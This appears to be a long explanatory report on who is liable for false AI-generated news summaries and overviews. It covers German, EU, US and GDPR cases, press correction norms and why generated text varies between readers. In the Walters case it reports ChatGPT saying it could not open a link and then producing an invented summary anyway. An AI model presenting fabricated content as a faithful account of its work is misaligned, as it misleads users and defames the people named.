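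Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the case involved an ordinary falsehood but an unusual theory of liability. The theory has some precedent in Germany, where a Kiel court ruled in 2024 against an automated business-information site that had published a damaging falsehood about a company. The court held that the operator could not disclaim responsibility for an automatic process when it had deliberately chosen to answer users' searches with AI.

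### Generated answers and the EU's hosting exemptions

*Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), a legal opinion by two law professors for Germany's media authorities, takes much the same view as the Munich judges. It concludes that an AI answer is normally the provider's own content. This is clearest for invented material, because there is no original for the provider to pass on.

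They take the same view of accurate summaries, which goes further than the Munich judges needed to go. If an AI search engine condenses a scholarly article into bullet points, the author did not write them and may disagree with them, so it would be odd to call them the author's content. The same reasoning applies to a reporter whose article becomes three lines in an AI overview. This view protects the reporter's outlet, because a court that treats the summary as the provider's words has no reason to hold the outlet responsible for them.

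Their conclusion also matters under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Articles 4 to 6 exempt certain services from liability for what their users supply. A hosting company, for instance, is not liable for illegal material that a customer stores with it unless it learns of the material and fails to act promptly. These exemptions cover only "information provided by a recipient of the service", in practice a user, and a generated answer does not meet that description.

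Arguing that the content still belongs to others also wouldn't help a provider much. Courts already hold an intermediary responsible for other people's material if it adopts the material as its own, exercises editorial control over it or plays an active role in presenting it. Oster and Busch think this defence would fail for AI search engines too, because these systems rephrase, reformat and sometimes mix unrelated material.

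They make an exception where users can clearly see that the provider is reproducing someone else's content, as with a marked quotation. If a chatbot accurately quotes a sentence from a Guardian article, attributes it to the Guardian, and the sentence later turns out to be false, the chatbot's provider has a reasonable claim to the more lenient treatment given to intermediaries.

On Oster and Busch's reasoning, the exception requires an original text to reproduce, so the false Mangione alert should not qualify, although it appeared under the BBC's name. Appearance alone is not a safe test, because an invented quotation has the same quotation marks as a real one, and a link to a newspaper beside a paraphrase does not make the paraphrase the newspaper's text.

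Oster and Busch also set out the arguments on the other side. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its drafters did not have AI answers in mind. Its definition of an online search engine allows results "in any format", which could include a written answer. The 2013 autocomplete ruling in effect applied a hosting exemption to Google's own content, and a court could extend that approach to AI answers. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for the whole Union.

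Leaving AI answers outside the Act would also have a drawback for victims. The Act protects intermediaries, but it also requires them to accept reports of illegal content and requires the largest services to manage the risks they create. A provider treated only as a speaker would lose the protection but could also escape those duties. According to press reports that Oster and Busch cite, the European Commission has been considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a designation that presupposes the Act applies to it. OpenAI apparently already considers itself bound by the Act. Oster and Busch find the legal position so uncertain that they ask legislators to clarify it.

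### How other German courts have ruled

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court described the same Google features very differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), decided on 1 June, the court refused an injunction to a perfume company that had objected to AI overviews and AI Mode answers listing cheap imitations of its branded scents. AI Mode is Google's chat-like version of search. The published text blanks out Google's name, but the features are recognisably Google's.

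The Berlin judges held that an ordinary user recognises an AI overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. They thought this would be true even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. They also found that Google did not steer what the answers contained, because that depended on which third-party information matched the query. The Munich judges had reached the opposite conclusion on both points.

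The two decisions conflict, but more narrowly than it seems. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presents them as an emerging debate, but the perfume company in the Berlin case relied mainly on trade mark law, which required it to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. A company can write a sentence that names brands without using those names to promote its own business. The case also did not depend on invented facts, since the websites Google summarized did compare the imitations with the originals. And the perfume company had expressly told the court that it was not complaining that Google had failed to act after being notified.

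The Berlin court's explanation of how the answers are produced is less convincing when the answers contain false statements. Third parties determine much of the raw material, but none of the pages linked in the Munich overviews had tied the publishers to the other companies. Even the Berlin judges recorded that Google's systems follow instructions for summarizing and generate a new text for every query. A newspaper editor also depends on what other people say, but is still seen as controlling the article.

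The regional court in Aachen has since ruled against Google in interim proceedings, banning false answers about a doctor. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the doctor learned of the answers from a colleague on 28 August 2026. When someone searched for his name and the German word for being suspended from duties, Google's AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September did not change this, and further searches produced similar texts.

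Two earlier cases had tested other routes. In Frankfurt in September 2025, a doctors' association argued that Google was abusing its market power by showing a false AI overview about penis-lengthening surgery. The court accepted that false overviews could breach competition law but found that this one, taken as a whole, was not false. In Hamburg the same month, the campaign group Campact obtained an interim injunction against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after its chatbot Grok posted on the social network X that taxpayers helped to fund Campact, which was untrue. The court treated xAI as responsible for the post, which appeared on Grok's own account.

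| Court | Product | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, 2024 | Automated business-information site | Damaging false report about a company | Operator liable for its own statement |
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | Google AI overview | Misleading medical information, under competition law | Refused, because the overview was not false as a whole |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Grok | False claim about a campaign group's funding | Interim injunction |
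| Munich, May 2026 | Google AI overview | False accusations of fraud | Interim injunction on most claims |
| Berlin, June 2026 | Google AI overview and AI Mode | Brand names in lists of imitation perfumes | Refused, because Google was not itself using the trade marks |
| Aachen, autumn 2026 | Google AI Mode | Another man's conviction attributed to a doctor | Interim injunction |

The rulings are fairly consistent, despite the one from Berlin. Courts held the company behind a generated text responsible when they found that the text made a false and damaging claim about an identifiable person or organisation. The two refusals came in cases where the text was not false or where falsehood was not the issue. All of these decisions come from regional courts and most are interim, so a higher court could still rule differently.

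None of the claimants was a news outlet complaining that an AI summarizer had falsely attributed statements to it. Oster and Busch point to a long-standing German constitutional ruling that protects people from being credited with statements they never made, and the Munich judges confirmed that companies also have a right to protect their reputation. An outlet in the BBC's position could plausibly combine the two to support such a claim, but it would be the first to test the argument.

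### Fault and Section 230 in the United States

American law asks two separate questions. Does the provider have immunity? And if it does not, was it at fault?

The immunity comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A search engine that shows a link to a defamatory blog is therefore protected. A company whose model writes a new accusation has at least partly created it, so on a plain reading the immunity should not apply. This argument resembles the Munich court's, although it starts from a different statute.

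However, losing the immunity does not by itself make the company liable. A private individual who sues for defamation has to show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. German law allows an injunction without proof of either kind of fault.

The main American decision is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. The chatbot first responded that it could not open the link, then produced a summary anyway. In the summary, the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

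In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. OpenAI had not relied on Section 230, so the judge did not decide whether it applied. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl already knew. She found that OpenAI was not negligent, because it had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. She reasoned that finding negligence simply because OpenAI released a model that can make mistakes would impose liability without fault. She also found that Walters had shown no recoverable damages.

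The Walters case is a poor guide to AI overviews, because the only reader was a sceptical journalist who had access to the real document. *Wolf River Electric v. Google* is much closer to the Munich case. Wolf River, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, sued in March 2025 over an AI overview that said the state's attorney general was suing it. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River claims that it lost customers as a result, a kind of damage that Walters could not show.

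In *Starbuck v. Google*, filed in Delaware in October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's models falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. He says he alerted Google well before he sued, which could matter a great deal because a public figure has to prove what the defendant knew. Google asked the court to dismiss the case in November 2025, arguing among other things that Starbuck had not identified anyone the statements had misled. Starbuck had already settled a similar claim against Meta. By the end of 2025, neither case against Google had produced a judgment on liability.

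Complaints matter in both Germany and the United States, but for different reasons. In Germany, the Munich judges treated a complaint as the start of the provider's duty to check. In the United States, a complaint is evidence that the company knew, or should have known, what its model was producing. A provider that ignores a specific, documented complaint is in a weak position under either system. Liability for harm done before anyone complains is much less certain, because in both the Munich and Aachen cases the victims had written to Google before going to court.

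### Control, checking and gain

The courts keep returning to the same practical considerations, and most of them point towards the provider.

The provider controls the model and its instructions, the retrieval system, and which queries get an answer. The source outlet controls only its own article, and could not opt out of Apple's notification summaries. The reader controls the question, which occasionally matters. Someone who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into an accusation has helped to create it and is unlikely to believe it. But most readers don't do this, and in the Munich case Google had suggested the loaded search term.

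A provider can check each summary against its sources, as the Munich judges observed, and the browser study by Xia and colleagues suggests that software can do much of this work. The check would have been easy in the Munich case because the leading source never mentioned the publishers.

Comparing a summary with its source won't reveal an error in the source itself. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that a mayor took a bribe, and an AI overview repeats the report accurately. The provider would have to investigate the mayor to discover the mistake, and it has no reporters. The case for a notice rule is much stronger here. German courts allow newspapers to trust reports from recognized news agencies, and a similar rule could protect a provider that faithfully summarizes a reputable outlet and names it. The Munich ruling gives providers little support on this point, but the sources in that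 case were anonymous reviews and a misapplied warning, so a court might treat a newspaper report differently.

It would make sense to divide responsibility according to who introduced the error. The provider would be directly responsible for anything its summary adds or distorts. If the summary accurately repeats and clearly attributes an outlet's false claim, the outlet would remain responsible for its own report, and the provider would have to act only once someone alerted it. This is more lenient toward providers than Oster and Busch's classification, under which even a faithful paraphrase is the provider's own content. It would also give providers a reason to quote and attribute carefully, though they would need to keep a record of each summary and its sources to prove where an error came from.

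Who gains from an AI summary has limited weight in law. The Berlin judges found that Google earned nothing directly from the links in its answers, and they followed European case law under which payment from advertisers does not by itself make a search company a user of the trade mark. Who gains does matter for fairness, though. Oster and Busch describe how AI answers reduce the traffic that pays for journalism, and an outlet that loses readers to a summary should not also have to pay for the summary's mistakes. Readers also gain by saving time, but a person falsely accused in a summary usually gains nothing from it, and a warning to readers cannot count as that person's consent.

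Under strict responsibility, a provider that risks a €250,000 penalty may decide not to answer any question about whether a business is honest, even when the business is a fraud. The reviews that Google produced in Munich included complaints about undelivered subscriptions. The judges did not accept them as proof, but a careful summary that presented them as unverified complaints might still have been useful to people thinking of subscribing. The risk is more tolerable with AI overviews than with search results, because the links remain available when the overview disappears.

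These rules are harder to apply to Apple's notification summaries. Apple wrote the software and decided to release it, so it has the same kind of control that the Munich judges found in Google's case. But the summary may exist only on the reader's phone, and only briefly. A notice rule would give Luigi Mangione almost no protection, since by the time he or his lawyers could write to Apple there would be nothing to take down. Apple would have to run any comparison with the original alert on the phone, before the summary appears.

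## How a false summary can be corrected

Even a careful check before a summary appears will miss some errors that someone must then correct. Newspapers have an established procedure for corrections, but it is designed for a single fixed text with an editor who is responsible for it.

### What a press correction does

A full correction has six steps:

1. Someone reports the error. Readers and the people named in a story often know things that the newsroom does not.
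2. A named person assesses the report, so the complainant knows whom to press for an answer.
3. An editor changes the text, which protects everyone who reads it from then on.
4. The newsroom adds a dated note saying what was wrong and what is right. The note is for people who read the earlier version and may have repeated it.
5. The note appears with due prominence, so that those people have a fair chance of seeing it.
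6. The record remains, and anyone can later check what the newspaper published and how it dealt with the mistake.

In Britain, the Editors' Code of Practice Committee requires editors to maintain in-house procedures that resolve complaints swiftly.

A newsroom that fixes an error in the text may also need to tell readers about it. Under IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media*, an outlet that deletes an article because of an error will usually still owe readers a separate correction, but if it amends the article, a footnote may be enough. An error in a headline may need its own correction, linked from the homepage, because more people see headlines than read articles. An error in an Instagram Story calls for a correction in another Instagram Story. The Press Council of South Africa's *Guidance note on publication of apologies and corrections* (2021) calls for a notice at the top of the article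 when the error affects the thrust of the report.

It can be hard for a publisher to say what was wrong with a story. IPSO ruled that the Telegraph's apology for its story about the family on £345,000 a year did not correct the record, because the newspaper could not tell readers what was false apart from the photographs. IPSO made the Telegraph publish the ruling, with a link on the top half of the homepage for 24 hours and another from the apology. Errors in AI summaries are easier to correct in this respect, because the original article normally supplies the right version.

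### One false sentence in four places

Suppose police have interviewed a head teacher as a witness in a fraud case, but readers see the sentence "Police arrest head teacher". How much of the usual correction process works depends on where readers see the sentence.

| Step | Newspaper article | Newsroom's own AI summary | AI overview | Phone notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Reader writes to the newspaper | Reader writes to the newspaper | Reader clicks a button below the overview | Reader reports the summary to the phone company |
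| Assessment | An editor | An editor | Nobody the complainant can name | Nobody the complainant can name |
| Change | Editor rewrites the sentence | Editor rewrites or removes the bullet | Provider adjusts the system, but the next search may produce new text | Nothing left to change once the alert has gone |
| Note | On the article | Beside the bullets | No fixed page to carry it | No page at all |
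| Prominence | Under the headline or on the homepage | At the top of the article | Only if the provider shows a note for similar searches | Only if someone sends a second alert |
| Record | Article and note stay in the archive | Only if the newsroom keeps the old bullets | Provider's logs, if it keeps them | Perhaps only a reader's screenshot |

A newsroom controls the page where its AI summary appears, so only lack of effort can prevent a full correction. A note that says only that a summary was removed, as at Bloomberg, is incomplete. IPSO expects even a social media correction to make clear what was inaccurate and give the correct information.

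With an AI overview, the head teacher can't find out who, if anyone, looked at her complaint. In the Munich case, Google attributed the improved text to machine learning, not to a decision about the publishers' notices. A correction note above the search results would also miss anyone who saw the overview but never ran that search again. Newspaper corrections miss many earlier readers too, but at least some of those readers return to the same homepage.

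A false summary in a notification is the hardest kind for the phone company to correct, but the outlet can send another alert to the same phones. The BBC could have told its app users that Luigi Mangione had not shot himself. However, it couldn't know which phones had shown the false summary, so many people would have first learned of the false claim from the correction. Phones might also have summarized the second alert, with the same risk of error.

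Missing records can also hurt the provider. In a 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, Google complained that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots" alongside the real mistakes. A public archive of what its system had shown would have let people tell the fakes from the real mistakes.

### What a provider can repair

The quickest repair is to block the summary. In January 2026 the Guardian found that Google's overviews on liver tests gave many numbers without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Google stopped showing overviews for two of the searches, according to the technology site Gizmodo (2026), and showed excerpts from ordinary results instead. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded searches could still produce an overview. Those overviews also stopped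 within hours of the Guardian's report, according to the Indian news site Storyboard18, although Google still offered users the option of asking the same questions in AI Mode.

A block is therefore fast, but it covers only the questions and products someone thought to block. It also removes any correct information in the answer. Google said its clinicians had found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate.

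Changing the instructions or filters works on a whole class of errors, including ones nobody has reported. After the advice about glue on pizza, Google announced several such changes, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Its system would try to recognize nonsense questions, rely less on satire and misleading user posts, and avoid overviews on timely news where accuracy was critical. Google also said it had tightened its controls on health. The Guardian found the liver summaries more than a year and a half later, so a general rule doesn't guarantee that a particular answer will be correct. An instruction never to report an arrest unless the source does would help the head teacher, but the model may not follow it every time.

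When a summary draws on an outdated or unsuitable page, the natural fix is to change what the system retrieves. This can work quickly, because a new, accurate page can change answers the day it is published. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing this in February 2026. It asked several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about a false claim just before publishing an article on it, and again afterwards. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real answered correctly the second time. Two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

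Over five months, Full Fact listed 33 cases in which at least one model made an error before publication, and six in which one did so afterwards. Five of the six were old errors that had persisted, and the sixth was a new error by Grok about Mamdani. These figures don't show what share of errors was corrected, because Full Fact does not say how many of the 33 cases it retested. Most of the claims also concerned images and videos rather than news articles. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that its consumer site "consistently debunked" the same claims. Both objections have some merit, but the persistent errors still show that publishing accurate information does not always correct a model's answers.

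One reason a published correction may not fix a chatbot's answer is that the chatbot may not search the web. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president in January 2026, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that "Nicolás Maduro has not been captured". Two days after the raid, researchers at the Tow Center asked it the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, and the researchers conclude in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that the system had failed to search on the earlier occasion. Searching costs money and takes time, so chatbots decide question by question whether to do it, and companies do not disclose how that decision is made. Even a perfect correction may have no influence over it.

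Retraining changes what the model produces from what it learned in training, but it is slow and expensive. Engineers cannot just delete the sentence about the head teacher, because a model does not store its knowledge as a list of sentences. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, but they then have to test whether the fix holds when people phrase the question differently. Retraining also does little about errors that arise in condensing a particular article, such as the false claim that Mangione had shot himself, which Apple's model produced by garbling an alert it was given.

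None of these repairs reaches people who have already read the false summary. The provider has to notify them, and no major provider appears to do so for false news summaries. Chatbot companies are in the best position to start, because the answer usually stays in the user's saved conversations, where the company could add a note beside it. A search company would have to identify everyone who saw the claim, however it was worded.

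Notifying people who read a false summary reduces their privacy, because the provider needs to know who read what. If the phone itself writes the summary, the phone company may have no such record, and many owners would prefer that. As a compromise, the phone could keep its summaries for a few days. The company could then send a correction to every phone, and each phone would display it only if it had shown the error.

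### Where to report a false summary in 2026

Anyone who sees a faulty AI overview can click "Bad overview" underneath it, choose "Report a problem", pick a category and add an explanation. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the report includes the person's latest search and its results, so Google receives a copy of the error. This solves part of the problem of the missing record. But the button appears only below an overview, so if a parent tells the head teacher about the false arrest, she has to make the text appear again before she can report it this way, and a new search may give a different answer. Google says it uses the feedback to improve overviews, but it does not offer the person a reply or promise to publish what it did.

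News outlets in the UK are getting a separate way to report attribution errors. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator, imposed rules on how Google's search service treats publishers (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Under the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must explain how it monitors the accuracy of attribution and how publishers can flag attribution that is inaccurate or missing. V2 Radio reports that Google has nine months to comply, which gives it until early March 2027. Google's page for site owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, already covers what to do about misattributed content.

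The CMA also requires Google to give publishers figures on how often its AI features show their content and how often people click through. Those figures will help an outlet judge how overviews affect its traffic, but they won't show how many errors other people have reported or how Google dealt with them. Publishers will also be able to keep their content out of overviews. Doing so prevents some future errors, but it also removes the publisher from the answer and doesn't correct what readers have already seen.

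People accused in a summary have had a harder time getting it corrected. The Munich publishers sent a letter and used the online form, but neither brought quick change. The Guardian's report on liver tests got faster results, which suggests that publicity works better than the official channel, though two cases are too few to establish this.

Apple lets a phone's owner report a bad notification summary, so the BBC would have to rely on reports from its audience or from staff who happened to receive the same faulty text. None of these companies appears to publish a log of complaints and outcomes, and Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals. IPSO's ruling on the Telegraph, by contrast, includes the date of the complaint, the arguments on both sides and the date of the decision. Unless providers publish similar records, outsiders can't tell how often a company rejects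 complaints.

### When the newspaper corrects its own article

Sometimes a summary is false because it accurately repeats an error in the article. The New York Times took 16 days to replace the false quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre, and any AI summary written during that time could have repeated it. After the outlet corrects the article, the old version can remain in the search engine's stored copy, the model's memory and other people's articles.

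Search engines work from copies of web pages, which they update by revisiting, or "crawling", the pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* reproduces Google's advice that a revisit can take from several days to several months, and that site owners can request an earlier one. The advice is for owners who have changed how much of their page Google may show, but Google picks up a corrected sentence in the same way. Google probably revisits busy news sites much more often.

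According to Search Engine Roundtable, deleted pages used to appear in AI overviews for a few days after Google had dropped them from its search index, but the search analyst Glenn Gabe believes from his own tests that this delay has ended.

No one appears to have tested AI summarizers on a large set of corrected news articles. The closest evidence comes from law and science, where official bodies publish corrections in a form that researchers can count. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) examined EU laws that were first published with errors and later corrected. Of the errors he could test for, 95.5% were still in a public dataset used to train legal models.

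Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about such passages without giving them any documents. More than half of the answers gave neither version, but 45% of the answers that did give one gave the wrong one. For example, all five models described a safety test for food packaging as optional, as in the first printing, although the corrected law makes it compulsory. He could not show that the errors came from the datasets he had examined.

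He then showed the models both versions side by side. They chose the corrected one in 53% of cases, little better than chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four models chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and the smallest model 65% of the time.

The labelled test was easy because the label largely gave away the answer. It is still useful to newsrooms because it shows that a clear, dated note on the article itself gives a model what it needs to prefer the new version. A note on a separate corrections page may never reach the model. Due prominence is a rule for human readers, but it would help machines for much the same reason.

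Models often miss a retraction when the text they are given doesn't mention it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three models on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had since retracted. Each model described at least 82% of them as not retracted, apparently because it only checked the supplied text for a notice.

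Models can also wrongly treat sound work as unreliable. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots, which on average recognized fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly classed as retracted almost 18% of the sound papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthesia researcher with many retractions, compared with about 4.5% of sound papers by other people. If a newspaper openly corrects its errors, chatbots could conceivably begin to treat its accurate articles as unreliable too.

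Errors can also pass from one AI text to the next. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models wrote short articles from a mixture of true and false accounts over five rounds. In one version, each round's articles became part of the material for the next. In the other, outside material took their place. By the last round, recycling articles had raised the share containing the complete false claim by about 7 percentage points but lowered the share endorsing it by about 8.

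The models often repeated the falsehood as something people were saying. Such an article looks balanced, but it still gives the next writer every detail of the error. Liu supplied three false accounts for every true one, and the effects varied between models and facts, so ordinary news should usually be distorted less. But a correction in the original newspaper doesn't change later copies.

### The Holmen complaint

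Individuals in Europe can also seek a correction under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. A complaint about ChatGPT is testing how that right applies to a language model.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime. The answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of his sons, and the gap between the boys' ages was close to the real one. Those details would make the story more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

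Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what his representatives call a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025), a digital rights group in Vienna, took the case to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify errors without delay. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, to have recipients of the output notified, and to consider a fine.

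These requests would require quite different repairs, and the case may depend on which of them count as reasonable. By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the chatbot no longer repeated the story, but Holmen's original conversation remained. Search may have hidden the error without removing it from the model, in which case it could return whenever the system does not search. In an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. noyb argues that OpenAI's general warning about inaccurate answers amounts to an admission that it cannot meet the legal standard. OpenAI could reply that the law requires reasonable steps, not perfect output.

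More than 20 months after the filing, in late November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending. The last development it recorded was on 30 June 2025, by which time Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. noyb had tried to prevent this by arguing that OpenAI's real decisions were made in the United States and that its Dublin office mainly handled sales. The date-of-birth complaint, which noyb filed in Austria in 2024, also went to Ireland and was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

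Even if Holmen wins, the ruling will be of little direct use to news organisations, because only living people have the right to rectification. A reporter could try to use it if a chatbot invented a quotation under her name, but her newspaper could not, and neither could the BBC over an alert it never wrote.

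## Whether text generated afresh for each reader can meet publication norms

A false summary is hard to correct partly because the next reader may see a different one. Many AI summarizers generate new text for every request, and some of the variation is deliberate.

### How a model picks the next word

To choose each next word (strictly, each "token", which can be part of a word), a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If word i has the score z_i, its probability is

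p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Here exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number the provider chooses. The model then draws one word at random according to these probabilities and repeats the process for the next word.

A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so likely words become likelier still. Suppose only two words can come next, and at T = 1 the true one has a probability of 95% and the false one 5%. The odds against the false word are 19 to 1. Halving the temperature squares those odds, to 361 to 1, so the probability of the false word at T = 0.5 is

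0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.0028,

or 0.28%. Doubling the temperature to 2 would raise it to about 19%. As T approaches 0, the model always chooses the likeliest word, and the false one never appears.

Lowering the temperature only helps if the most likely word is true. If the model gives the false word 60% at T = 1, halving the temperature raises that to 69%, and near zero every reader gets the error. A model trained while Francis was pope could easily be in this position after his death. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, rejects lowering the temperature as a cure because doing so makes output more repeatable but leaves outdated or wrong associations in the model. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) makes a similar point about exam questions. The models' total scores barely changed over five runs,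 but a model with stable scores can still misread the same kind of question every time.

Outsiders often can't tell what temperature a product uses. OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's setting, according to *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), though many people assume it is 0.7. At that temperature, the 5% word in the example would appear about 1.5% of the time.

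### Why texts differ even at zero temperature

Even if a provider's model always chose the most likely next word, readers would not all get the same summary, most obviously because the inputs differ. Apple's false line about Mangione came from a bundle of alerts, and a phone with a different set of alerts would have given the model different text to summarize.

In search products, the retrieved pages also change. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) ran 100 Google queries twice at the same moment and compared the sources in each pair of results. On average, 66% of the distinct sources across a pair of AI overviews appeared in both, compared with 78% for ordinary search results. The figure for overviews fell to 55% when one search came from a phone and the other from a desktop computer. Replacing "what is" with "what's" could also change the sources, and the generated text tended to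 differ more when the sources differed more.

Providers also update their models, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that they can do so silently under the same product name. A newsroom that tested a tool in March may therefore be using a different version in April.

The last cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds that back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds up to 1,240.

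*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the remaining variation to this effect. Servers process several people's requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. A reader's summary can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company asked an open model 1,000 times, at zero temperature, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

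Both birthplaces are correct, but the same effect could lead a model to write a false word instead of a true one. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much word probabilities shift when other requests share the hardware. In the four models they tested, the shifts were significant for words with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for words close to 0 or 1. When one word has a probability close to 1, a model will usually write it whether the server is busy or quiet. If "arrested" and "wanted" have similar probabilities, the server's workload could affect which one the model writes.

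Engineers can remove this kind of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that higher numerical precision also makes the variation nearly negligible, but Fu and colleagues note that it can double the memory a model needs. A provider that accepted slower or more expensive software could therefore offer exactly repeatable summaries, but only for the same input and the same version of the model.

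### How much repeated answers vary

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared pairs of Google searches for the same trending query, made on different dates over a 40-day period. When both searches produced an overview, the texts were identical in only 0.06% of cases and the sets of links in 0.24%. Much of this variation may be desirable, since the news had often changed between searches. The researchers note that some answers to popular queries may come from a stored copy, so people who search at nearly the same time may see more similar texts than these figures suggest.

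New wording is harmless if the meaning stays the same, but regenerating an answer sometimes changes its meaning too. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a test of five AI search products on questions whose answers could be yes, no or mixed. Google's overview answered no when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, then yes five minutes later. Between 9% and 27% of verdicts changed within five minutes, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero where the product allowed it.

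Sampling caused only part of this variation. An OpenAI model with a search tool changed its verdict in 18% of cases at its normal temperature and 9% at temperature zero. For Gemini, the figures were 20% and 15%. A model classified the answers and may have introduced errors. A change from "yes" to "mixed" also counted as much as one from "yes" to "no", so outright reversals must have been rarer than the percentages suggest.

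*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026), a newer test, found much less variation, with both models giving highly consistent answers overall. Researchers took 15 questions about bird flu from public discussions and put each one to the models 30 times, both in its original form and in five rephrased forms. They measured consistency with software that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning and compares them. This method can show that two answers cover the same ground, but it may also rate "Netanyahu arrested" and "arrest warrant for Netanyahu" as very similar, even though they make different claims.

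The two results are compatible if most repeated answers have the same gist and a few differ on a point that matters. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, similarly found that identical queries often drew on substantially different sources even when the answers sounded alike. It describes each response as "one draw from a distribution". None of these studies had a product summarize the same news article hundreds of times, which would be the most direct test of how often regenerating a faithful summary produces a false one.

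### What publication norms assume

Press codes were written for fixed text, and they rely on four of its properties. The text is identifiable, so a complainant can quote it and a press council can compare it with the article. Someone can review it before release. All readers get the same text, so one well-informed reader can protect the others, as Iris did when she questioned the Poilievre quotation. A record remains if the parties later disagree about what appeared.

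An AI summarizer can preserve more or less of this depending on its design. It can generate one summary per article for an editor to review, as at the Wall Street Journal, or store one and show it to everyone without review. It can also generate a new summary for every request.

| What the norms assume | One summary, reviewed | One summary, stored without review | A new summary for every request |
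|---|---|---|---|
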